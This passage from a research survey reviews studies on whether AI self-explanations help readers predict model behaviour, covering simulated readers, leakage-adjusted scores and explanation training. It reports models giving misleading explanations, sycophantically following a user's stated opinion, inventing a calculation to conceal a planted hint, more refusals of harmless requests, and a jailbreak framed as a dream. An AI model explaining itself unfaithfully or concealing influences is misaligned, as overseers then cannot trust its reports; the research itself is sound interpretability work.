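Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not write out hidden reasoning before they answer, so access to such reasoning cannot be the whole cause. But another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what helped readers was not specific to the target model. It may have been general reasoning that many language models share, or a reason to expect the same answer again.

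This comparison is weak evidence of how an interpretability agent would perform. The outside models had not studied the target and were explaining their own answers, which happened to match the target's. An agent could test the target on hundreds of records before writing an explanation, so it might well overcome such a small disadvantage.

### A misleading answer to a trolley problem

In the full version of GPT-5.2's dilemma about four men and four women, a self-driving car with failed brakes can either continue into a barrier, killing the men, who are inside the car, or swerve and kill the women, who are crossing on a red signal. Each group includes two doctors and an executive.

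GPT-5.2 defended its choice of the barrier by pointing out that four people die either way, and argued that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. When the men and the women swap places, a reader applying this explanation would reason as follows:

1. The number of deaths is still equal.
2. Swerving still means steering into pedestrians.
3. The model should therefore choose the barrier again.

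The model chose to swerve. The four men died in both versions, so the rule "when the numbers are equal, I spare the women" would have predicted both answers. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and also switched. Two answers from each model are too few to establish such a rule, especially since models can answer differently when asked again. But the stated principle clearly did not decide the second case.

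Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five readers predict wrongly after seeing it. This happened for about 6% of explanations from Gemini 3 Flash, 8% from GPT-5.2 and 15% from the smallest Qwen 3 model. The definition does not require that readers were right before they saw the explanation, so some of these cases may just have been hard to predict.

Misleading explanations did not usually hide a social bias. In the income predictions, they were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but no more common when race, sex or age changed. In one exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white executive who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her job as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a divorced Black woman with the same job, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status.

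Some errors were unavoidable because the target models were inconsistent. The researchers estimated the best possible score by imagining a reader who always knew the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, this reader would have achieved a normalised gain of 78%, compared with 36% for the actual readers. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%. Better explanations could therefore have helped readers much more.

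### Reasoning, quotations and single words

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by Hong and Roth, compares self-explanations with *feature attributions*, which identify the parts of the input that most affected an answer. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and a simulated reader, GPT-5 mini, predicted their answers to a different question about the same passage. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

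| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Post-hoc explanation | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attributions rewritten as fluent prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

An explanation that quotes a single word gives readers too little to work with. Quoting a sentence is much more useful, but it matters which one. For Llama 3, a randomly chosen sentence gave a gain of about 4 points, compared with 17 for the most influential one.

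In the paper's formal description, the reader receives the passage, but the printed prompts contain only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. If those prompts are complete, the large gains could come simply from quotations that showed the reader part of the text the target model was answering from.

That would also explain why fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit. According to one quoted sentence, Arthur Woolf invented a method of reducing heat loss in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805. The rewrite included only the patent, which was the subject of the first question, so a reader who was then asked about the earlier invention could no longer find its date. This is close to label leakage, because the explanation provides facts needed for the next answer without showing how the model uses them.

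The gains also depended on which model was the reader. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini, the gain from Llama 3's chain of thought fell from 24 to 18 points, and the gain from quoted sentences fell from 17 to 4. Chain of thought helped more with both readers, but Mayne and colleagues found the reverse for the Qwen 3 models, whose short explanations to the user were more helpful than their full reasoning. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so readers may have struggled to find the important points in the reasoning. In the experiments on Wikipedia passages, a chain of thought was only about 30 to 35 words long. How much the text helps seems to depend on its length and content, not on whether the model wrote it before or after answering.

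### Who chooses the edited questions

In all of these experiments, the score depends on the questions as well as the explanations. Without an explanation, Hong and Roth's volunteers were right 82% of the time when an edit changed a quantity and 36% of the time when it reversed an assumption. Explanations could therefore add little when a quantity changed. They could have helped much more when an assumption was reversed, but they often did not cover the condition that had changed.

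Chen and colleagues had a language model write each edited question after reading the explanation, then discarded questions that the explanation did not answer. This tests whether an explanation is right about the cases it covers, but does not penalise it for leaving out something important. Sonnet's explanation of the executive's income might have done well on questions about other executives, since nothing in it would have prompted a question about race. Mayne and colleagues found the omission because they chose their records without reference to the explanations.

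The distance between the two questions also matters. When Mayne and colleagues let records differ in up to one, three or five features, Qwen3-32B's normalised gain fell as the limit rose. An explanation of one decision is most useful for similar cases, but a developer may care more about very different ones, such as how a model tested on ordinary patients will treat an unusual patient.

Hong and Roth regard edits that produce larger gains as a more informative test. That is reasonable when comparing explanations, because we can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones on a test where none of them help. But choosing questions for their large gains would exaggerate how useful explanations are in general. When the test is used to reward an agent, someone else should choose the questions without seeing the agent's explanation, and the questions should resemble the situations in which people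 will need to predict the model.

### Why these results look better than the older ones

The older experiments on highlights, rules and heat maps mostly found no clear benefit, while explanations from every model in Mayne and colleagues' study helped. This is partly because a sentence, unlike a heat map, can name the property that mattered. A reader told that an employee is likely to leave because she joined recently can apply that directly to someone who joined five years ago.

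The tasks are also easier to reason about. The records had 8 to 13 features with familiar names, and at most two changed. By contrast, Arora and colleagues' participants had to predict a model that might add up the effects of a hundred words. Results may be less encouraging on more realistic tasks, as Karvonen and colleagues found when they tested self-explanations on real user conversations.

The difference in sample size also makes the contrast look sharper than it is. Mayne and colleagues could measure each model's gain to within about one percentage point. Hase and Bansal could measure gains only to within about ten points, so they could have missed gains as small as those in Mayne and colleagues' study.

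The baselines and scoring rules also differ. Chen and colleagues had no baseline, and the simulated readers in the StrategyQA experiments lost marks for declining to guess. The 80% precision and the 30-point gain therefore cannot be compared directly with the older figures.

The most important difference is probably the readers. Mayne and colleagues used only language models, which can read every explanation carefully without tiring. They may also share habits of reasoning with the target model that people do not. The one experiment here that measured people's accuracy with and without self-explanations found a gain of 2 points, similar to the older results. That experiment was small and used explanations from GPT-4, so newer models might help people more. But the large gains come from simulated readers, so they are not evidence that people would learn as much.

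## Replacing human readers with language models

Researchers replace human readers with language models mainly because human studies are slow and expensive. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 24,560 combinations of settings, including the dataset, target model and type of explanation, for about $7. One of the human studies described below paid 80 people $2.50 each to compare three kinds of explanation with a baseline. Simulated readers can stand in for people only if models and people use explanations in similar ways.

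A model can also predict the same item with and without an explanation in separate conversations, so it can't improve through practice, as Hase and Bansal's students might have. Models are available when the intended readers are not. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, suggest using models to refine explanations meant for doctors before taking up the doctors' time.

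### What a substitute has to get right

A simulated reader does not have to match a person's accuracy. If models scored 20 points higher than people with every explanation, they would still rank the explanations in the same order as people do. The difference would not harm training, because training compares candidate explanations with one another.

To choose between explanation methods, researchers need average scores from models and people to rank the methods in the same order. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues call this *general alignment*, and distinguish it from *absolute alignment*, where models also give the same individual answers as people.

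A training reward has to identify the most helpful of several explanations of the same behaviour, so ranking methods correctly on average is not enough. One method's explanations could be more helpful on average to both language models and people, while the most helpful of ten explanations from that method is different for each. Training would then favour the explanations that help the models most.

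The agreement between the simulated reader and human readers also has to hold during training. Researchers check it on ordinary explanations, but training can reward any explanation that raises the score, which could include explanations that help the simulated reader but confuse people.

### A reader trained for one task

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* introduced SimEvals, which replace the human reader with a small neural network. Chen and colleagues start with a task that people might use explanations for and generate many examples of it with correct answers. They train a separate network for each kind of explanation, giving it the information a person would see, then test it on new examples.

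They compared these networks with people on two new tasks. In one, readers saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and had to say whether a model would give a longer version a higher price. In the other, they had to detect a fault in a model's training data, where the average age had replaced the real ages of some high earners. For each task, 20 people saw each kind of explanation. Each person practised on 15 examples with feedback and then answered 15 more. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and for the networks with the most data.

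| Explanation | Furniture: network | Furniture: people | Data fault: network | Data fault: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 | 100 | 67.4 |
| GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 | 100 | 64.4 |
| None | 60.3 | 48.6 | 67.3 | 40.7 |

(A GAM, or generalised additive model, adds up a separate effect for each feature, and those effects serve as the explanation.)

When explanations differed greatly in how well they worked for the networks, they differed similarly for people. LIME was by far the best explanation on the furniture task and much worse than SHAP and GAM at revealing the data fault. A researcher who had used the networks to choose explanations for a human study would have chosen well both times. Chen and colleagues also used the networks to help design the study of data faults. The networks did poorly when they were given explanations for ten or fewer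 people's records, so participants were shown plots that combined explanations for 1,000.

The network matched people less consistently when differences were small. On the furniture task, SHAP raised the network's accuracy by about 5 points compared with no explanation, but people who saw SHAP did 7 points worse than those who saw none. Neither difference is reliable, and Chen and colleagues warn against relying on such small gaps, though a training algorithm would still respond to them.

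People may have done badly with SHAP because they misread it. A positive score for length means that this item's length pushed its price up compared with a typical item, not that a longer item would cost more. In a pilot study with a fuller definition of the scores, many participants made this mistake, so the researchers shortened the definition. The network learns what the scores mean only from the correct answers, so it does not start with this misreading.

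Chen and colleagues also compared their networks with Hase and Bansal's students on the income records. The explanation methods ranked in the same order for both: networks scored 100% with LIME, 94% with Anchor and 89% with no explanation, while students scored 82%, 76% and 71%. But the networks saw an explanation of the item they were predicting, and LIME's weights add up to an estimate of the model's output. Hase and Bansal had designed their test to avoid this label leakage. The students' scores also combine forward and counterfactual tests, so this match is much weaker evidence than the two new studies.

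### Consistent rankings from general-purpose models

ConSim uses a general-purpose language model as the reader, with no special training. The explanations are lists of *concepts*, which are patterns in the target model's internal activity that a program has labelled with words. For a model that guesses people's occupations from short biographies, a concept that counts towards "dentist" might be labelled "Dentistry, teeth, board-certified".

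The reader first gets a description of the task and, in some versions, the concepts that matter for each class. It may then study examples with the target model's outputs. Finally, it predicts the outputs for new texts without seeing explanations for those texts, since these could reveal the answers. Scores from different settings are not comparable, so Poché and colleagues compared explanation methods within each setting and ranked each method by how many of the others it usually beat.

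With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the reader, non-negative matrix factorisation came first on all four datasets. Sparse autoencoders were among the next best overall. Two older methods, which compress the model's activity into as few dimensions as possible, ranked below giving the reader no explanation. In a partial repeat with two of Google's Gemini models as readers, non-negative matrix factorisation again came first, and only methods next to each other in the ranking swapped places.

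The benefit of having any explanation was less consistent. The condition with no explanation ranked last of seven on the biographies but second on IMDB film reviews.

Agreement between three language models shows that the ranking does not depend on one particular reader, but people might still produce a different ranking because the models could share the same biases. ConSim acknowledges that it has no proof that people would agree with the models. It also reports that explanations made no detectable difference when GPT-4o-mini could see the real class names, and suggests that the model may have been ignoring the explanations. Explanations clearly helped once labels such as "Class_0" replaced names such as "surgeon".

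### Solving the task and ignoring the explanation

In September 2026, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues examined both conditions in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* and found a shortcut in each. They used six datasets, with four open-weight language models as readers, and added word highlights and written reasons to the kinds of explanation tested.

In the simplest condition, the reader saw only a description of the task, the names of the classes and the text to classify. Without explanations or examples of the target model's outputs, it still predicted more than 70% of the outputs correctly on several datasets.

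The researchers had chosen the items so that the target model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. A reader's score is therefore:

score = ½ × (share matched where the target was right) + ½ × (share matched where the target was wrong)

As in Hase and Bansal's test, a reader that solves the task perfectly but ignores the model scores 50%. To reach 70%, even a reader that matches every correct output must also match some of the errors:

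0.7 = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4

The reader model must therefore reproduce at least 40% of the target model's errors, without having seen any of the target's behavior. The same texts probably mislead both models. For example, a dentist's biography that mostly describes operations could make either model answer "surgeon". A reader that makes the same mistakes as the target can still score well, even though balancing the items stops a perfect solver from doing so.

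On IMDB, all four readers identified the true sentiment of more than 90% of the reviews without examples or explanations. Because they did not share the target model's mistakes, they matched its answers only about half the time, as the formula predicts. Examples and explanations had little effect on the match rate, and the readers kept giving the correct sentiment even though they were asked to predict another model's answer.

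A high score without explanations doesn't necessarily invalidate the test, because the gain is the score with explanations minus the score without them. The more serious problem is that explanations hardly changed the predictions. Any two versions of the prompt, with or without explanations, led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time. For three of the four readers, concepts generally added only one to three points, and written reasons gave no reliable benefit. The fourth reader, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with every kind of explanation.

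Very different explanations could lead to the same score. In a test with the classes "dentist", "physician" and "surgeon", the explanation of "dentist" from a sparse autoencoder included words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". The explanation from an older method listed "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the class. The reader scored 71.2% with each explanation.

Poché and colleagues conclude that the readers relied mostly on their prior knowledge of the task. The explanations may instead have contained little that the readers didn't already know, and the researchers acknowledge that their results don't prove the readers didn't use them. Explanations helped most on a dataset with categories that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge was less useful. This fits their conclusion, but explanations can also add more when a task is harder.

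Telling the readers to reproduce another classifier's answers, even when their own answers would differ, generally lowered their scores. But none of the readers had more than about 15 billion parameters or reasoned before answering, so more capable models may do better. Those models may also have more knowledge of the task and depend less on explanations, like the stronger of Hong and Roth's two simulated readers.

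### Revealing what the hidden labels mean

Hiding the class names was supposed to prevent this shortcut. A reader that recognises a surgeon's biography can't give the right answer if it does not know whether surgeons are "Class_0" or "Class_1". To show that this creates another shortcut, Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that does nothing except name the class. It works as follows:

1. The explanation associates "Class_0" with the concept "surgeon".
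2. The reader now knows what the label means.
3. It reads a new biography and decides for itself that the person is a surgeon.
4. It answers "Class_0".

The explanation contains no information about how the target model makes decisions. It only makes the first shortcut available again. Yet with the names hidden, it scored 2.2 points higher than the best real method, the sparse autoencoder, and 13.8 points higher than no explanation. With the names visible, where it has nothing to reveal, it differed from no explanation by only 0.2 points.

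Real explanations can benefit in the same way, since a concept labelled "Dentistry, teeth" also reveals which class contains the dentists. Removing the class names from the explanations would not solve this, because synonyms and related words reveal just as much. The clear gains in ConSim's version with hidden names may therefore partly measure how well each method identifies the classes.

A person who learned that "Class_0" meant surgeons could use this shortcut as easily as a language model could, so replacing the models with people would not fix the test.

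### What the recommendations would repair

Poché and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Include more of the target model's errors. This lowers the score of a reader that just solves the task. If 80% of the items were errors, a perfect solver would score only 20%. On a task with two classes, however, a reader that noticed this could score 80% by always giving the wrong answer, so half is a safer share.
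- Use new or difficult tasks that a reader can't solve from prior knowledge. This addresses the first shortcut more directly and leaves explanations more room to help.
- Include an explanation that only reveals the labels. It doesn't prevent the second shortcut, but a method that fails to beat it has not shown that it explains anything about the model.
- Use several readers, report their results separately and prefer more capable ones. An average over all four readers would have hidden the fact that explanations made Llama worse.
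- Use enough random samples, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance. With 20 test items, one prediction changes the score by 5 points, which is more than most of the gains from concepts. The researchers therefore combined five samples into groups of 100 items.

These changes would make it harder to score well without using the explanation, but none of them would show whether the readers use explanations the way people do.

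### How often people and models agree

A few studies have given people and models the same explanations. Agreement was closest in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, where people and models judged what answer, if any, an explanation implied for a new question. On StrategyQA, people agreed with one another at 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 agreed with people at 0.49, and the older GPT-3 at 0.34.

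On a second task, predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, GPT-4 agreed with people (0.30) slightly more than they agreed with one another (0.27). Agreement among people was so low, however, that matching it is not much of an achievement.

These readers had to accept the explanation's claims, so they had less opportunity to take the first shortcut than readers who predict the model's answer directly. This may be one reason GPT-4 did so well.

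Agreement was much lower when readers predicted the model's answers. Hong and Roth found that a simulated reader gave the same yes/no prediction as people in 60% of cases without an explanation and 59% with one. Suppose one reader is right 63% of the time and another 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

0.63 × 0.75 + 0.37 × 0.25 = 0.57

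An agreement of 59% is close to what two unrelated readers might produce. The simulated reader could also decline to guess, which may have lowered the figure.

A reward depends on whether an explanation improves a reader's prediction, and the evidence that language models can replace human readers in judging this is also weak. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used a small language model, T5, as their reader and checked it by making predictions themselves on 600 items. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.53 with T5's on whether an explanation gave away the answer, but only 0.29 on whether it helped or hurt the prediction. The human readers were experts who knew the purpose of the test, so ordinary readers might have agreed with T5 even less.

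Bombassei De Bona and colleagues tested whether language models would reach the same overall conclusions as people. They repeated a study in which people saw explanations of an app's decisions about whether a driver was over the alcohol limit or a chemical was safe. Some explanations gave the causes of a decision, and others described what would have changed it. The original study had nine statistical results, covering how helpful people found the explanations, how well they predicted the app's decisions and how confident they were.

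The two best of seven language models reproduced six of the original study's nine results. All seven did best on the prediction task and worst on confidence. Qwen 2 72B, one of the top two, matched every prediction result. But a model with an even chance of matching each result would match six or more of the nine about a quarter of the time, and these two were the best of seven. The original study may also have been in the models' training data. The agreement on predictions is encouraging, but it comes from a single study of two similar kinds of explanation.

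Later work has nevertheless relied on such results. ConSim cites this experiment to support its use of simulated readers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also uses a trained model as the reader, based on an earlier correlation with how useful people found explanations.

Low agreement on single items would matter less if the differences between people and models were random, because random differences would cancel out over many predictions. But some differences may be systematic, since some of the Diplomacy hypotheses misled people although most of the same type had helped the model judges. To find out which kind of difference dominates, researchers could compare how much several explanations of the same behaviour help people and models on the same items. They would have to repeat the comparison as training changed the explanations. In their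 human studies, the SimEvals researchers took care not to select explanations that would mislead people while helping the network. A training algorithm that used the network's accuracy as its reward would not exclude such explanations.

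## Training explainers on whether a simulated reader predicts correctly

Several research groups have trained explainers on how well a reader, usually a language model, can predict the target model from their explanations. None trained an interpretability agent, and most trained a model to explain itself. Their results still show how explanations change when prediction becomes the goal, and two groups then tested their explainers' explanations on people.

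### A score that discounts leaked answers

Hase and colleagues made one of the first attempts at this kind of training in 2020. Their target models and simulated reader were all versions of the small language model T5. The target models answered questions and explained their answers. Some questions tested common sense, and others, from a dataset called SNLI, asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

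One common-sense question asked what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The explanation was that people who run too hard are "likely to be exhausted", and one of the possible answers was "exhaustion", so a reader could work out the model's answer from the explanation alone. Good explanations often mention the answer, so this isn't necessarily a fault. By the T5 reader's estimate, even human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time on the common-sense questions and 97% of the time on SNLI. But if nearly every explanation leaks, we can't learn much from a high average accuracy about what else the explanations contain.

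Hase and colleagues therefore proposed *leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS), which they calculate as follows:

1. The reader tries to predict the model's answer from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking.
2. Within the leaking group and the non-leaking group, the researchers calculate the usual simulatability gain, with the question alone as the baseline.
3. They average the two gains, giving each group equal weight.

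LAS = ½ × (gain in the leaking group + gain in the non-leaking group)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 10 points, while the other 10 lower accuracy by 20 points. The ordinary average gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7 points. LAS is ½ × (10 − 20), or −5 points.

The adjustment made a large difference. One target model, which wrote its explanations after seeing its own answer, let the reader predict 99.97% of its answers on SNLI, but its LAS was only 4.3 points. Another, which wrote explanations from the question alone, had an accuracy of 94% and a LAS of −15.8, because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the reader. Because LAS weights leaking and non-leaking explanations equally, half of the score depends on a few unusual items when almost every explanation leaks. The 4.3 points had a margin of error of 4.1.

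### Training the explainer and the reader together

Hase and colleagues then trained the explainer and the reader jointly. The explainer's reward was:

reward = α × p(answer | question and explanation) − (1 − α) × p(answer | explanation alone)

Here p is the probability that the reader gives to the model's actual answer, and α sets how heavily leaking counts against the explanation. If α is ½ and the reader gives the answer a probability of 0.9 both with and without the question, the reward is zero. If the probability is 0.9 with the question but 0.4 without it, the reward is 0.25. The reader was trained at the same time to predict better. The reward applied only to explanations, so it did not push the target model to change its answers to suit the reader.

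The researchers tried two training algorithms. The table shows LAS before and after training with the more stable one.

| Target model | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains from the question alone | SNLI | −15.8 | −10.1 |
| Explains from the question alone | Common sense | −7.1 | −6.3 |
| Explains after seeing its answer | SNLI | +4.3 | +3.0 |
| Explains after seeing its answer | Common sense | −1.3 | +3.1 |

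Only the change in the first row was statistically significant, and that score remained well below zero. Training did reduce leaking, from 86% to 75% of explanations in the last row. The other algorithm, a form of reinforcement learning, was unstable. In one case, LAS fell from −1.3 to −9.2.

Nobody tested the trained explanations on people. When Hase and colleagues made predictions themselves to check the T5 reader, they used human-written explanations and explanations from a model without this training. They warn that joint training may widen the gap between human and simulated readers, because two models trained together can come to use words in ways that people don't understand. Even without joint training, people were better at predicting answers given by people, and T5 was better at predicting answers given by models, with an average difference of about 13 points.

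### Counterfactual Simulation Training

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) applied the idea to much larger models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The explanation is the target model's chain of thought, and the reader is another language model, which stays fixed during training.

Most of the experiments used questions with two possible answers and a planted cue, such as a professor's opinion or a note that marks one answer as correct. The reader sees the question with the cue, the model's reasoning, and the model's answer, then predicts what the model would answer without the cue.

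In one example, a woman asked whether it was morally unacceptable to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and added that she thought the answer was no. The model answered no, but it answered yes when her opinion was left out. Before training, its reasoning noted her opinion but justified the answer by calling the offence minor. After training, it argued that the answer should be yes, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. A reader could now predict that the model would answer yes without her opinion.

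Each round of training works as follows:

1. The target model answers each question with and without the cue.
2. The reader predicts the answer without the cue twice, once after seeing the model's reasoning and once after seeing only its original answer. The prediction from the answer alone is the *outcome-only baseline*.
3. If the reader predicts correctly from the reasoning, the reasoning counts as faithful.
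4. If not, an untrained copy of the target model rewrites the reasoning to state the cue's influence. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the reader predicts correctly.
5. Training makes the faithful or rewritten reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely.

Apart from a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite, the training loss for one question is:

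loss = −R × log p(faithful reasoning and answer) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(unfaithful reasoning and answer))

p is the probability that the target model writes that text. Training lowers the loss, so it raises the probability in the first term and lowers the probability in the second. R is a weight, which Hase and Potts set to 5 when the reasoning changed whether the reader was right, either by correcting a prediction that was wrong from the answer alone or by making a correct one wrong.

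The weight can affect how often the target model follows cues. From the answer alone, the reader rarely predicts that a cue had any influence, so most of its mistakes are on questions where the cue changed the answer. Those questions get the higher weight, and training on them teaches the model to follow the cue as well as to say that it did. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in large models, whereas a higher weight could increase it. They also trained the model on some of its own answers to questions without cues, to keep those answers stable.

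### Large gains on planted cues

The training cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to about 35% of questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. A reader that always predicted "no influence" would therefore be right 65% of the time without detecting anything. To avoid rewarding this, Hase and Potts used a different score:

score = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

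A reader that never suspects a cue clears every uninfluenced answer but catches no influenced ones, so it scores √(1 × 0), or zero.

With gpt-oss-120b as the target, training raised this score by 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On SNLI, the reader caught 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the other cases. The outcome-only baseline's score barely changed, so the improvement came from the reasoning and not from changes in the answers. The score also improved on cues that the model had not seen in training. Telling Qwen3-235B exactly how the test worked raised its score by only 11 points, compared with 36 for training.

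Rewriting was important to this success. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which can only choose among explanations the model already writes, took more than ten hours to reach a score that rewriting reached in two. On new cues, it levelled off at about 67%, compared with 81% for rewriting. Rewriting left the length of the reasoning almost unchanged, but reinforcement learning increased it from 137 words to 187, apparently because longer reasoning tended to score better. An agent trained with reinforcement learning might also learn to write more than its readers need.

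The cue experiments are an unusually easy case for the explainer because there are only two possible answers. Once the reader learns from the reasoning that the cue changed the answer, they know the original answer was the other one. That information is true and useful, but the reader does not have to work out how the model would handle a different kind of question.

### Small gains on general questions

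For a broader test, a language model wrote related questions, for example by swapping "most" for "least" or asking about a different object. Hase and Potts kept only questions on which the target model and the reader disagreed about the right answer, which limited how well the reader could predict the model from its own knowledge of the task. Poché and colleagues have since shown that simulated readers can make predictions this way.

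In one pair, the model had to determine whether "The man is hiking" follows from a description of a man with a backpack looking at white objects on the ground. It answered no, reasoning that he might be on a street. In the edited description he was on a mountain trail, so the reader predicted that the answer would change, but the model still answered no. After training, the model's reasoning on the original question was that the man could just be standing. That reason also applied on the trail, and the reader predicted correctly.

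On these questions, training raised the reader's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two datasets, the advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points and from 1.5 to 3 points. On two others, accuracy rose just as much for readers who saw only the answer, because the model's answers had become more consistent. MMLU showed no improvement.

Another experiment may explain the difference. Hase and Potts moved the cue from the original question to the edited one, so the model had to guess which cue was coming and describe how it would respond. Describing its response to the wrong cue did not help the reader. They infer that training works less well when the model cannot anticipate which features of the question will change. Interpretability agents would have the same difficulty if they did not know what kinds of inputs their readers would face.

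Training also failed on cues that count against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect. When Qwen3-235B trained directly on such cues, its score on new questions rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that support an answer. The model had learned the training examples perfectly but failed to generalise from them. Hase and Potts suspect that this failure is related to language models' known difficulties with negation. Training also did not transfer between planted cues and general questions.

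All the readers in these experiments were language models. The main experiments used the same reader for training and testing, so they don't show whether the improved reasoning would help a different model, let alone a person.

### When the reader is a formula

The experiments with *Self-CTRL*, by Pres and colleagues, include a case where no reader needs to interpret anything. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, to imitate 100 biased coins by writing out sequences of heads and tails. For 50 coins, they also taught the model to state the probability of heads. For another 40, they rewarded it according to how well its stated probability predicted its own flips:

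reward = (heads × log p + tails × log(1 − p)) ÷ number of flips

Here p is the stated probability of heads. If the model wrote 70 heads and 30 tails, stating 0.7 would earn −0.61, 0.5 would earn −0.69 and 0.9 would earn −0.76. The most accurate statement always earns the most, however it is worded.

Pres and colleagues kept the last ten coins out of this stage. On those coins, the R² between the stated probabilities and the model's actual flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model that had learned the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62. Rewarding predictions therefore worked about as well as supplying the right answers, at least when the explanation is a single number.

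### Rules about refusals

Pres and colleagues also had Llama write rules in ordinary language for when it would refuse a request. Each rule described in two or three sentences how Llama handled a category of requests, such as those involving private information. Llama separately responded to real requests from that category. Eight copies of Llama, each instructed to reason from a different moral viewpoint, judged whether the response followed the rule, and their average score was the reward.

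These jurors saw the response instead of predicting it. Pres and colleagues had tried asking jurors for predictions, but the probabilities varied too little to be useful for training, and the jurors tended to judge whether a response was good instead of whether it fitted the rule. They consider this switch away from prediction the biggest limitation of their method, because a vague rule is compatible with many responses without predicting any of them.

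Early on, the model often gave the same rule, "be safe", for every category. So the researchers asked for specific criteria and chose jurors with conflicting moral views, who were likely to disagree about what a vague rule required.

### When the target model becomes more predictable

The reward can rise because the rules describe the responses better or because the responses follow the rules more closely. Pres and colleagues trained for each of these separately. They had a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, predict whether Llama would refuse or comply with 400 borderline requests. They report the normalised gain used by Mayne and colleagues, and the last column of the table converts it into the predictor's accuracy when given the rule.

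| What was trained | Accuracy without rule | Normalised gain | Accuracy with rule (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | −0.09 | about 71% |
| Rules | 73.2% | +0.81 | about 95% |
| Responses | 78.5% | −0.29 | about 72% |

Training the rules raised the accuracy of readers who saw them by about 24 points and barely changed the accuracy of readers who didn't. Training the responses slightly raised accuracy for readers with the rules but raised it more for readers without them, because the model drifted towards the cautious behaviour that a reader would expect of any well-behaved chatbot. The measured gain from the rules therefore fell.

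By other measures, training the responses succeeded. The share of harmful requests that got through on a standard safety test fell from 15% to 0.5%, though refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. A reward based on raw accuracy would have credited the rules for this change in behaviour. That would matter if developers trained a target model alongside the agent that explains it, but not if the target model were fixed, because the agent could then only improve its explanations.

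The large gain from training the rules may also reflect less understanding than it seems to. In one example, a user asked the model to read applicants' personal statements and identify minority candidates who might struggle with a university's "traditional values". The original rule for such requests prohibited promoting discrimination, but the model agreed to help. After the rules were trained, the model still agreed, but the rule now covered only things like suicide instructions, recipes for explosives and the home addresses of public figures.

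The new rule is less misleading, because a reader can infer that the model will help with anything less extreme. But if the model complies with most borderline requests, readers might predict its behavior nearly as well from that fact alone.

When Pres and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, which complied with almost every request from the start, the jury's scores rose but predictions improved little. The training data contained so few refusals that a vague rule and a precise one could earn the same reward. A prediction reward therefore needs inputs on both sides of whatever boundary the explanation describes.

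### Learning to read a model's internal activity

Huang and colleagues trained an explainer that works from Llama's internal activity instead of its text. In their *Predictive Concept Decoder*, an encoder selects 16 of 32,768 learned concepts for each token. A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with a small trainable addition, then uses those concepts to answer questions. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to select concepts that would help answer many questions.

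Training begins with ordinary web text, cut into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens each. Llama reads the first two, the encoder compresses its activity on the second, and the decoder predicts the third. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to improve this prediction. The target is the actual third piece of text. Huang and colleagues also tried using Llama's own predictions as the target, but this worked slightly less well. They then trained the decoder alone to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as whether the user had a job.

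In one test, researchers asked Llama to find a very large prime number and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoder revealed the hint more often. In another test, the researchers disguised a request for dangerous instructions as a story about a dream. The decoder identified the harmful aim about half the time, compared with less than 30% for every other method.

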